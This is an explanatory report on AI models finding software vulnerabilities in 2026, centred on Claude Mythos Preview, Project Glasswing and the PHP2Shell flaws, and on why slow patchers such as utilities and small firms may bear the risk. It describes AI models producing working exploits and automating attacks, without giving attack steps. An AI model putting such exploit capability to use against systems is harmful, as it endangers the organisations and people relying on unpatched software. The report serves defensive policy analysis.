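# AI vulnerability discovery and cyber risk to critical infrastructure and small organisations

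## How software flaws are found, fixed and attacked

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the system should not allow, such as reading private records or taking over a computer remotely. Almost every large program contains some. For most of the history of computing, finding them was slow work done by a small number of specialists, which gave some protection to everyone who ran old software. In 2026 AI models began to find flaws in large numbers, many of them in code that banks, hospitals, water companies and corner shops have relied on for years. A flaw remains on each user's system until someone writes a fix and the user installs it. Users who install fixes late, or never, keep running software with publicly known flaws. Operators of critical infrastructure and small organisations are often among these users, so it is unclear whether AI discovery makes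 them safer along with everyone else or shifts risk onto them.

### The life of one flaw

One recent case went through every stage in public. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, fixed two related flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. PHP is open-source software, which means anyone may read and reuse its code. Its maintainers, the people who look after the code, are often volunteers. The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

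*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) recounts how, in 2024, a developer noticed signs of a new vulnerability while repairing a flaw found in PHP's first outside security audit in years, which had just taken place. At that point there was no exploit, meaning a working way to use the vulnerability. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation now calls a "structural failure". Throughout, the flaw was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed.

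On 11 August 2026, twelve days into an audit of PHP, the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the problem to run code on other people's servers. OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake that day. Calif's researchers had used AI tools and built working exploits, which the 2024 developers never had. The fix became the foundation's top priority.

Maintainers have to check whether each reported flaw is real. At PHP, a member of the security team reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict, as Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Over the same period it dismissed over 100 other reports because the problem was not real, somebody had already reported it, or the team could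 not reproduce it. These figures give an idea of how the maintainers spend their time. They do not give an exact true-positive rate (the share of reviewed reports that prove to be real vulnerabilities), because a duplicate may describe a real flaw.

Calif and the others followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the maker privately and publishes after an agreed time. This gave the PHP team time to write patches (software changes that remove vulnerabilities) and get them to the biggest web-hosting companies before the public release. The two CVE numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, a day before the patches came out. Once published, the flaws were n-days, publicly known vulnerabilities that some users have not yet patched. A patch protects only those who install it, and publication also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what has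 changed.

The first attempts at exploitation, the use of an exploit against a real target, came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and mass activity followed soon after their release, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker concludes that some skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. But Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, said in The Kathmandu Post's *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) that the foundation had no evidence of successful exploitation before disclosure, or on patched sites afterwards. In the second week, the security analyst Sanabria had seen attacks on decoy servers but no breaches, and judged that the publicly available exploits did not work. Both flaws were very hard to exploit, so other flaws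 of similar reach may do more damage.

Both also scored 9.2 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Such a score rates how bad a flaw could be, but doesn't show whether anyone is using it. Defenders check that against known-exploited lists, which catalogue vulnerabilities seen in real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the company VulnCheck each keep one.

### Two days or two years

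A user's exposure window runs from when attackers can use a flaw until that user installs the patch. Its length depends on the user as much as on the flaw, so two users of identical software can have very different windows. In an invented example, a web-hosting company and a dental practice run the same program.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | A programmer writes the mistake into the code |
| 8 January 2024 | A researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately |
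| 4 March 2024 | The maintainers publish a patch and a CVE entry |
| 5 March 2024 | Attackers have a working exploit, and both exposure windows open |
| 7 March 2024 | The hosting company installs the patch; its window closes after two days |
| 5 March 2026 | The dental practice replaces its old server; its window closes after two years |

For fifteen years the flaw harmed neither organisation. The maintainers then did everything right, but the two organisations' outcomes still differed by a factor of several hundred. If attackers had found the flaw first, both organisations would have been exposed before a patch existed, and even the diligent hosting company would have stayed exposed at least until the maintainers released one.

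The table simplifies how long users stay exposed. Some who promptly installed the October patches had to patch again because one of the fixes was incomplete, as Arghire (2026) reported a month later in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Others had no official patch to install, because PHP's maintainers support only recent versions. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists version 8.1 and older as receiving no official release. The internet-scanning company Modat counted 4.4 million internet-facing PHP services on the day before the patches. Of those whose version it could read, about 79% ran a version without official support, according to its *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026). That share probably overstates how many users have no fix available, since some operating-system suppliers write their own fixes for old versions. Users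 without such fixes stay exposed until they move to a newer version, which can mean rewriting a website that nobody has updated in years.

### Who tends to install late

Critical infrastructure means services such as electricity, water, hospitals, transport, communications and payments, whose failure would quickly disrupt or endanger ordinary life. Many operators run both office computers and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and signals. This equipment often stays in service for decades, and an operator cannot restart a turbine whenever a patch arrives. Even in ordinary large organisations, patching cycles typically run 30 to 60 days because staff have to test each change and plan how to reverse it, according to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*.

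In this report, a small organisation is a firm or public body with few or no security staff. Surveys use different size limits, so two figures for "small businesses" may describe quite different firms. Some small organisations also run critical infrastructure, such as a village water utility with one part-time technician.

National grid operators and dental practices both tend to run old software systems with too few people to look after them. On the day of the PHP release, operators had to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to confirm that it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A firm with a security team and an up-to-date inventory can find out in minutes whether it runs PHP, while a firm without them may not know whom to ask.

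Both groups also depend on suppliers. Sanabria points out that PHP runs inside twelve-year-old home routers, network storage boxes and office appliances. Their owners generally cannot patch it themselves and need an update from the manufacturer, which may have stopped issuing them long ago. Sanabria considers these devices low risk as long as they are not exposed to untrusted networks, and puts internet-facing websites first. Depending on a supplier can also help a small organisation. A shop whose website sits with a large hosting company may have received the October patch early, without knowing there was a problem, while a shop with its own server had to notice a warning and act on it. WordPress, whose software runs a great many small websites, published such a warning on the day, *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026), which urged site owners to act immediately.

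### Why old code still holds flaws

Old software can still contain undiscovered mistakes, even though people have had the longest time to find them. Programmers usually reuse existing code for common functions, so one old mistake can end up in thousands of products whose makers never examined that code. Few people are employed to examine it. The PHP Foundation, for example, supports a language used across most of the web and has one full-time staff member and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Commercial software has had more money but not always more scrutiny. CERT-EU argues that for decades the market rewarded vendors for releasing features quickly, while users suffered the consequences of undiscovered flaws. On this account, the flaws now coming to light built up over those years and are not a sign that software is getting worse.

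Automated testing filled part of the gap. Its best-known form, fuzzing, feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing has found many flaws, and large open-source projects now depend on it, but random input seldom produces the rare combinations of conditions that expose some mistakes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an example from FFmpeg, a video-processing library used in many other programs. Testing tools had run one faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw, which was 16 years old when Anthropic's AI model found it. A flaw's age is a poor guide to its danger, and Anthropic's own researchers did not rate this one as critical.

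The oldest flaw in that first batch was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. It had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a part of the system that dates from 1998. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the search took a thousand runs of the model, cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they warn against giving that figure much weight because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A medium-sized company could afford the full sum, and so could many criminal groups.

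### What changed in April 2026

AI had a part in both attack and defence before then. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools to assist real attacks. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and said that it would not release the model to the public. The model's larger advance over earlier ones was in exploiting flaws. In Anthropic's tests on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since patched, its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an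 exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could begin repairs before others had a comparable model. Both Anthropic and CERT-EU expected that interval to be short, and CERT-EU pointed to the progress of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

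## Three views of where the risk goes

Anthropic's head start for selected defenders protects a dental practice only if the resulting fixes reach the practice's computers. Analysts disagree about how often that will happen and how much harm will follow when it doesn't. The late-patcher view is that easier discovery shifts risk to whoever installs fixes last. The long-run defence view is that defenders gain more than attackers once they have worked through the backlog of old flaws. The surplus view is that attackers never lacked ways in, so a larger supply of flaws changes little. Some people hold two of these views, for different periods or different kinds of software.

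### Risk moves to whoever patches last

The most detailed case for the late-patcher view predates Mythos Preview. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, write about "trailing-edge organizations", meaning those that rely on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install patches. They contrast these with companies such as Google, which search their own software for flaws and have the people to act on what they find. Their argument rests on four premises:

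1. Most stages of an attack have needed skilled people, and there are far fewer such people than there are vulnerable organisations.
2. Many badly defended organisations have therefore escaped attack because they were not worth an attacker's time.
3. AI reduces the labour that each attack takes, and it shortens the time between the publication of a flaw and a working exploit.
4. Trailing-edge organisations can't speed up to match, because their repairs still depend on staff, budgets and old systems.

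If all four hold, these organisations will face more attackers, and sooner after each disclosure. Matching today's best defenders would not be enough, since the time available for patching would keep shrinking.

The two main cases offered for this view are both failures to install patches. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of Windows computers, two months after Microsoft released a patch that would have protected them. In the same year the US credit-reporting agency Equifax received a warning about a critical flaw in a piece of open-source software. Its staff finished patching within days but overlooked one application in an old part of the company's systems. Attackers got in through it two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, internal auditors had told Equifax to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory, and the company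 had done neither. Equifax had a security team and an executive in charge of security, so trailing-edge organisations are not always small.

These cases also show that late patching did great damage before AI was involved. The late-patcher view adds a forecast that such attacks will become more frequent and reach less prominent victims. It therefore depends heavily on premise 3, which has some direct evidence behind it. One of the two authors exploited several serious published flaws within hours using Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024. Carlini and colleagues report that turning a published flaw into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and that Mythos Preview did it faster, more cheaply and without human help.

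Premise 4 has wide support among policy researchers. The Washington think tank CSIS warns in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that if defenders keep working mainly at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than users can patch them. It expects open-source projects, small and medium-sized businesses, and power and water utilities to lag because they often lack money, urgency and expertise. Aspen Digital, the technology policy arm of the Aspen Institute, puts the point more strongly: "Vulnerability discovery has stopped being the constraint." It says the limits are now report checking, maintainers' capacity and users' ability to absorb patches.

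CSIS's warning is conditional, however. CSIS mainly argues that AI can transform cyber defence if governments and companies deploy it quickly. It also notes that small firms may already be getting safer as they move their data to large cloud providers.

Users could end up worse off even if AI sped up the writing of both patches and exploits. Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled this before the current generation of AI, in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They estimated from past data that about 80% of flaws had a patch on the day of disclosure, while only about half had an exploit within 50 days. Installation was much slower. After 100 days, only about half of all machines had patches for half of the flaws. Writing patches faster would therefore save little time, while writing exploits faster would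 remove most of the defenders' lead. According to CSET's one-page summary, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, if technology made both instantaneous, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without it. Lohn and Jackson call their models highly uncertain, so the direction of this result is more reliable than the figure.

AI developers have issued similar warnings. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In his testimony to a US House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) said that thinly defended operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, but he expected that to change as attackers automate more of their work. Carlini and colleagues wrote that attackers could have the short-term advantage if developers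 are careless about releasing models, and that the transition may be "tumultuous" in any case. They advised organisations to shorten their patching cycles and plan for critical flaws in unsupported products.

### Defenders gain in the end

The long-run defence view starts from two things that only defenders can do. A developer can scan code before releasing it, when a flaw cannot yet hurt anyone, and can write one patch for every user when a flaw turns up later. Attackers can also reuse their work across many targets, but a patch ends that reuse wherever users install it. Schneier (2026) writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that fixing a flaw in the code denies it to attackers forever. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* urges policymakers to favour defences that protect many organisations at once, because these do the most good at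 the least cost.

Defenders may also have the easier technical task. Six days after the Mythos announcement, Schneier wrote in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that finding a flaw to fix it is easier for an AI model than finding it and also building an attack. He expected this advantage to shrink as more powerful models reach the public.

The boldest statement of the view is *The zero-days are numbered*, by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla argues that, until recently, skilled people could find flaws that automated tools missed. This favoured attackers, who could spend months looking for a single flaw while defenders had to worry about all of them. After fixing 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified, Mozilla reported that it had found no kind of flaw that people could find and the model could not. If that is right, the maker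 of a program can now easily find flaws that would once have taken an attacker months of expert work. Mozilla concluded that the flaws are finite and that defenders can finally find them all.

That conclusion depends on how the code is written. Mozilla argues that Firefox's flaws are finite and findable because people designed the browser in parts that other people can understand. It warns that AI-written code may become too complex for people to follow, and that the number of new flaws could then grow as fast as the ability to find them. Mozilla also has a team that can drop other work to fix the flaws it finds, which many open-source projects lack.

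### A model of the turning point

Anthropic expects defenders to gain in the long run but allows that attackers could gain first, and a simple piece of mathematics shows how both could happen. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program contains N flaws, of which an attacker finds A and the defenders find D, each at random. The number of flaws that the attacker can expect to know and the defenders to have missed is

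A × (N − D) / N.

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have found 9 that the defenders missed. If each side finds 50, that number rises to 25. Past that point it falls, because the defenders have found most of what the attacker finds, and it reaches zero when both sides find everything.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla had earlier objected to searching for flaws at all. He argued that a flaw found by a defender is unlikely to be one an attacker also has, so fixing it barely reduces the number of flaws the attacker can use. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this holds while both sides find few flaws, but not once they find most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that different automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders.

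The model covers only zero-days. In it, a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it, which is true for a user who installs the patch at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not work out what happens to a device that never receives a patch, but the result follows from the same assumptions. If defenders publish everything they find, attackers can learn of those flaws too, and the device is open to every flaw that either side has found.

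| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws usable against someone who patches at once | Flaws usable against a device that never gets a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 90 | 9 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The right-hand column never falls. Better vulnerability discovery eventually protects users who patch promptly, but it keeps adding ways into devices that go unpatched. The column is an upper limit, because attackers will not build an exploit for every published flaw, and one serious flaw may be enough to compromise a device, so fifty more would make little difference. Even so, it shows that the late-patcher view and the long-run defence view can both be correct about the same program.

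### How far the fuzzing comparison goes

Carlini and colleagues cite fuzzing, or automated testing with random inputs, as evidence that defenders come out ahead. When developers first used fuzzers on a large scale, some people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, but defenders adopted the tools more widely, and fuzzing became a routine part of securing important open-source software. Anthropic expects language models to follow the same course once the field settles into what it calls a new equilibrium.

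The history is encouraging, but fuzzers and language models differ in how they run out of flaws to find. Lohn and Jackson describe discovery with a power law, in which the rate of new finds falls as testers spend more time on a program. The exponent sets how steeply it falls. Earlier research put the exponent for basic fuzzing between two and four, and Lohn and Jackson used three. For groups of people working separately, it was about 0.4. Doubling the time spent cuts the rate to an eighth with an exponent of three, but only to about three quarters with an exponent of 0.4.

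When the exponent is above one, a technique can only ever find a limited number of flaws, so a faster search lets developers fix them early, perhaps before release. When it is below one, the formula sets no limit, and a faster search may simply produce a steady stream of flaws for maintainers to repair and users to patch. Lohn and Jackson concluded in 2022, when automated tools were still no match for human researchers, that tools which keep finding new flaws, as people do, "may actually hurt more than they help". Mozilla's finding that Mythos Preview matches the best human researchers suggests that the model's exponent is closer to theirs, although results from a single browser are not enough to estimate it.

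Mozilla would presumably reply that real programs contain a limited number of flaws, whatever the formula implies. That must be true of any program that stops changing. For a small organisation, it matters most whether the stream of patches slows within months or continues for a decade. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, leans towards an early slowdown. It argues that Mythos Preview had many easy flaws to find, and that severe flaws tend to be simple to spot for anyone who reads the right code. The post calls its estimate of what future models will find a best guess, and it also expects slow patching and old systems to leave people acutely vulnerable for a while.

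A second difference is that Mythos Preview can also work out whether a crash is useful for an attack, whereas a fuzzer produces the crash and leaves that work to a highly skilled person. Few people could turn flaws into exploits, which limited the harm attackers did with fuzzers. Defenders cannot count on that protection this time.

The comparison with fuzzing is weakest for devices that never receive updates. Fuzzing helped users because developers repaired what it found and users installed the repairs. Murphy and Stone describe how that last step failed for some users after the 2014 disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that other companies had built into their products. The repair was simple, and people running ordinary web servers, browsers and virtual private networks could install it quickly. Owners of industrial control systems and network firewalls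 had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software, and if the manufacturer had gone out of business, the repair never came. Better discovery could not have helped those owners, because they already knew about the flaw and had no way to remove it.

*What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026), an essay published two weeks after the Mythos announcement, sorts systems by how easily they can be patched. Schneier and his co-author expect defenders to benefit where patching is easy, as with phones, browsers and major internet services. Cars, electrical transformers, refrigerators and industrial equipment are often hard or impossible to patch. Schneier and his co-author recommend placing such equipment behind a restrictive, regularly updated firewall. This can protect a device without patching it, but only if its owner knows it is there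 and has someone to manage the firewall. On whether AI favours attack or defence, they answer "the defense eventually, probably", but allow that a few years of constant hacking may come first.

So the fuzzing comparison supports a narrower claim than the one Anthropic draws from it. It gives good reason to expect that well-maintained software, and the people who keep their software up to date, will become safer, but little reason to expect the same for unmaintained software, such as that in a water pump controller whose manufacturer closed in 2015.

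Anthropic holds the late-patcher view for the short run and the long-run defence view after that, which is consistent if the transition ends. It also has a commercial interest in both forecasts, because it sells AI models and customers have more reason to buy them if they believe that attacks are about to get worse and that AI is the best defence.

### Attackers already had enough to work with

The surplus view begins with the usual ways attackers break in, which are published flaws that organisations have left unpatched, passwords that other criminals have stolen, and employees who can be tricked into letting them in. If these already give attackers more openings than they have time to use, something else must limit the number of attacks, such as a shortage of labour, the difficulty of making money, or the fear of arrest. Adding thousands of new flaws would then make little difference to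 that number.

Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that automating one part of an attack may not greatly increase the number of successful attacks, because some attackers hold back for fear of retaliation. AI use before Mythos fits this account. In September 2025, according to Axios' *Cybersecurity 101 still applies in the AI world* (2025), attackers were mostly using AI for things they already did, such as writing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving access), researching targets and creating new strains of malware. That report came out more than six months before the Mythos announcement, so it describes attackers who had weaker models.

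WannaCry offers some support too. Murphy and Stone estimate that it caused more than $4 billion in economic damage, yet victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. Attackers who break into hundreds of thousands of computers may still earn little, so criminals who want money may have little use for access they cannot turn into income. However, the attackers' low income did not reduce the victims' losses.

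Most of the critics of Anthropic who sound as if they hold the surplus view are making a narrower claim. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has followed the flaws credited to Anthropic since April. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 CVEs, two of which attackers had exploited, and wrote that "the danger narrative isn't adding up". He criticises Anthropic's account of Project Glasswing, but he also calls AI an effective tool for finding vulnerabilities and says its importance goes well beyond any single model.

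Garrity's figures are useful evidence about the flaws Anthropic reported, but weaker evidence about attackers with their own AI models. Anthropic tells maintainers about flaws so that they can repair them, and most of its findings are not yet public. One would therefore hope to see little exploitation of those flaws, whether or not attackers are finding others themselves. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells vulnerability products and Garrity measured exploitation with the company's own list. His count is still useful because it rests partly on public records that others can check.

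In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In April he had called the launch a publicity exercise, but added that everyone panicking about the consequences was right about the problem. His doubts about Mythos make his forecast darker, because he noted that the security company Aisle had found the same flaws with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. If so, holding back one model protects people less than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

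The experts in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* come closer to the surplus view. They said AI is likely to worsen existing problems, so many companies can defend themselves adequately by doing the basics well. Phil Venables, a venture capitalist who used to run security at Google Cloud, said models already on sale would find plenty of flaws in most companies' code, which implies that easy discovery began before Mythos. The article also cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that about a quarter of incidents at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved a software vulnerability. Most of the other incidents would presumably have happened even without flaws in the software.

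But the experts did forecast that risk would worsen. They said that the familiar defences still work, which helps only organisations that have them. Morgan Adamski, who works on cyber risk at the consultancy PwC, recommended controls on who can reach which data, better management of user accounts and a working programme for handling vulnerabilities. She also said that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up with AI-powered threats. Organisations that struggle with the basics are roughly what Murphy and Stone mean by trailing-edge.

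### The same premise with the opposite conclusion

Murphy and Stone accept the surplus view's main factual claim, that the number of attacks depends on skilled labour and not on a shortage of vulnerable targets. They conclude that risk will rise sharply, because AI can do much of that labour. The two views therefore differ less on whether attackers had enough flaws to exploit in the past than on how many of their other limits AI removes.

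Labour looks like the easiest limit to remove. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that by July 2026 most AI systems could carry out cyberattacks automatically, although they still did better when skilled people used them. He was particularly concerned about people who gain the ability to attack without first acquiring the skill. They often come from outside any professional community and have never learned its rules about what not to do.

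Fear of being caught may last longer, but Murphy and Stone expect it to weaken. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as the tools they reuse and the hours they keep, and an AI system need not share its operator's habits. Murphy and Stone also doubt that criminals will spare important targets out of caution. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause wide disruption, but drivers across the American South were already panic-buying petrol. This part of their argument is a prediction, and they expect defenders to eventually develop new ways of identifying attackers.

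Small organisations could face more attacks even if newly found flaws turn out not to matter. Lohn and Jackson modelled a phishing campaign in which an attacker tries to trick at least one employee without alerting the defenders. With ordinary emails, which fooled 3% of recipients, the attacker's best chance of success was 28%, achieved by sending 26 messages. With emails as persuasive as carefully tailored human-written ones, which fooled 30%, the chance rose to 84% with only nine messages. Better automatic detection brought the chance back down to 28%.

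A person can write nine emails by hand, so a bank that skilled criminals already target might notice little change. Organisations that had never been worth the effort of nine well-researched emails would see the difference. In this case, risk moves towards small organisations without any new software flaw, and faster patching would not stop it. The surplus view may therefore be right about how attackers get in, but that gives small organisations little reason to feel safer.

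### Questions that divide the views

An average across all users won't show which view is right, because the typical computer could become safer while the tenth that are slowest to be patched become much more dangerous to own. Five questions distinguish the views better.

- Are the flaws real? Every forecast of a flood assumes that the reports describe genuine and serious mistakes. If many are false, duplicated or trivial, their main cost is the time that maintainers spend reading them.
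- Are they attacked, and how soon? The surplus view implies that attackers will ignore most new flaws and go on using stolen passwords, deception and old unpatched software. The late-patcher view implies more exploitation, and less time between disclosure and attack.
- Are they fixed in time? The long-run defence view needs maintainers to write patches and users to install them. Success at the first and failure at the second would protect prompt users and help attackers against everyone else.
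- Who has the models? Defenders benefit from a head start only while attackers lack comparable tools, and only if the defenders who most need the models can get them and use them.
- Who is left exposed? A hospital with equipment it cannot update, a shop that rents all its software from a cloud provider and a small firm with an old server in a cupboard could each end up with a different answer.

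## How many flaws AI finds and how many are real

Published totals for the flaws that AI found in 2026 range from 442 to 129,000 for Anthropic's models alone. The public CVE catalogue lists 442, and outside reviewers confirmed 6,009. The total rises to 37,966 if it includes suspected flaws, most of them unreviewed. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of companies that use the models. The disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is mostly about which figure is closest to the number of real flaws.

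### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

The best-documented figures come from Anthropic's own search of open-source code. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in this code by early March 2026, a month before the Mythos announcement. Since May, Anthropic (2026) has kept a public dashboard that tracks its findings from discovery to repair.

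| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |

The May review figures appear in VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* (2026). The number of reports sent by then comes from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, notes that Anthropic uses "disclosed" on the dashboard to mean reported to maintainers, though readers could easily take it to mean made public.

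Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model has produced, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic engaged six outside security firms to try to reproduce some of the candidates and judge whether each is real and how severe it is. By November the firms had reviewed about one candidate in six. They had reviewed more than three times as many as in May, but the number still unreviewed had grown from about 21,000 to about 31,600. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

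Reporting is also slow. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings count as reported to maintainers. Duplicates probably make up part of that gap. Anthropic believes the rest are real flaws but has not yet had the capacity to report them, so maintainers cannot start fixing them.

### What the 94.2% rate measures

If 94.2% of the unreviewed candidates were also valid, they would include nearly 30,000 more real flaws. However, Anthropic prioritises reviewing candidates that look critical or highly severe, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. In May, Mythos Preview had rated about 27% of all candidates that way, but they made up roughly nine in ten of those reviewed. The published rate therefore mainly describes the candidates that the model rated most severe.

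The lower-rated candidates may be just as reliable. Subtracting one set of May figures from the other leaves about 150 lower-rated findings that reviewers had examined, of which about 140 were valid. But the sample is small and reviewers may not have chosen it at random, so the true rate for the unreviewed ones could be higher or lower than 94.2%.

"Valid" also covers real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that attackers cannot normally reach. Anthropic counts them because the firms finish their review before the maintainer gives a verdict. A firm can therefore correctly confirm a bug that the maintainer has good reason not to treat as a vulnerability. Finding such a bug does not make users safer, and somebody still has to read the report. Anthropic calls the number of valid findings "one proxy for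 impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

### How serious the flaws are

The models overrate the severity of real flaws more often than they report false ones. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidate flaws as high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of them and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic used this last rate to estimate that the 6,202 candidates contained nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity. This extrapolation is safer than applying the validity rate to candidates of every severity, because it covers only those with the same initial rating as the reviewed ones. It still assumes that the reviewed candidates were typical.

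Maintainers agreed with the model even less often. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at published findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude placed 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers placed 51.3% there. Garrity suspects that Claude was making a generic judgement, without detailed instructions from a specialist in severity ratings. Together, the two comparisons suggest that any count of "serious" flaws based on the model's own ratings should be reduced by about two fifths.

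That correction leaves open whether the flaws AI finds are more serious than those people find. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) compares published flaws that AI probably found with those found by other means. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the AI-found flaws could let an attacker run code remotely, against 26% of the others. On its own risk scale, Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws low risk and 58% medium, compared with 69% low and 28% medium for the others.

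These percentages leave about 3% of each group above medium risk. A smaller share of the flaws AI found were trivial, but the share in the most dangerous range was no larger. Google's analysts attribute the difference mostly to the people directing the search, who tend to point AI at infrastructure and other sensitive code. A volunteer who pointed the same model at a minor program might well find flaws that are less serious.

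### Duplicates and withdrawn findings

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a digital fingerprint computed from the details of the finding. Anthropic publishes the details once the period of private disclosure ends, and anyone can then check that they match the hash. This stops Anthropic from quietly rewriting a finding, but a matching hash doesn't show that the finding was a real flaw.

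On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. VulnCheck found that Anthropic had marked 419 of them as withdrawn, up from 245 in September, and about 1,650 as duplicates, up from two. (VulnCheck gives both 1,654 and 1,670 for duplicates; the lower figure fits its other totals.) Duplicates make up about 23% of the ledger, and withdrawn entries another 6%. VulnCheck reports duplicates as 4.4% of Anthropic's findings because it counts all 37,966 candidates, most of which are not in the ledger.

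Garrity asks how the true-positive rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. This is partly because the rate counts a duplicate of a real flaw as valid. The duplicates also seem to come mainly from reports that the outside firms never reviewed. Anthropic says three of its totals fell in November because it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. One of them, the number of findings sent directly to maintainers, fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 in November, about as much as duplicates rose. If this reading is right, the 94.2% rate is compatible with the duplicates, but it is little guide to the quality of the unreviewed reports that maintainers received.

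Garrity had also warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the same flaws, and he takes the jump in duplicates as confirmation. But a duplicate in Anthropic's ledger is a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, while an entry that repeats a known issue is marked "withdrawn". The 1,650 duplicates are therefore mostly evidence of poor sorting. They still made extra work for maintainers, many of whom had received reports of the same flaw more than once.

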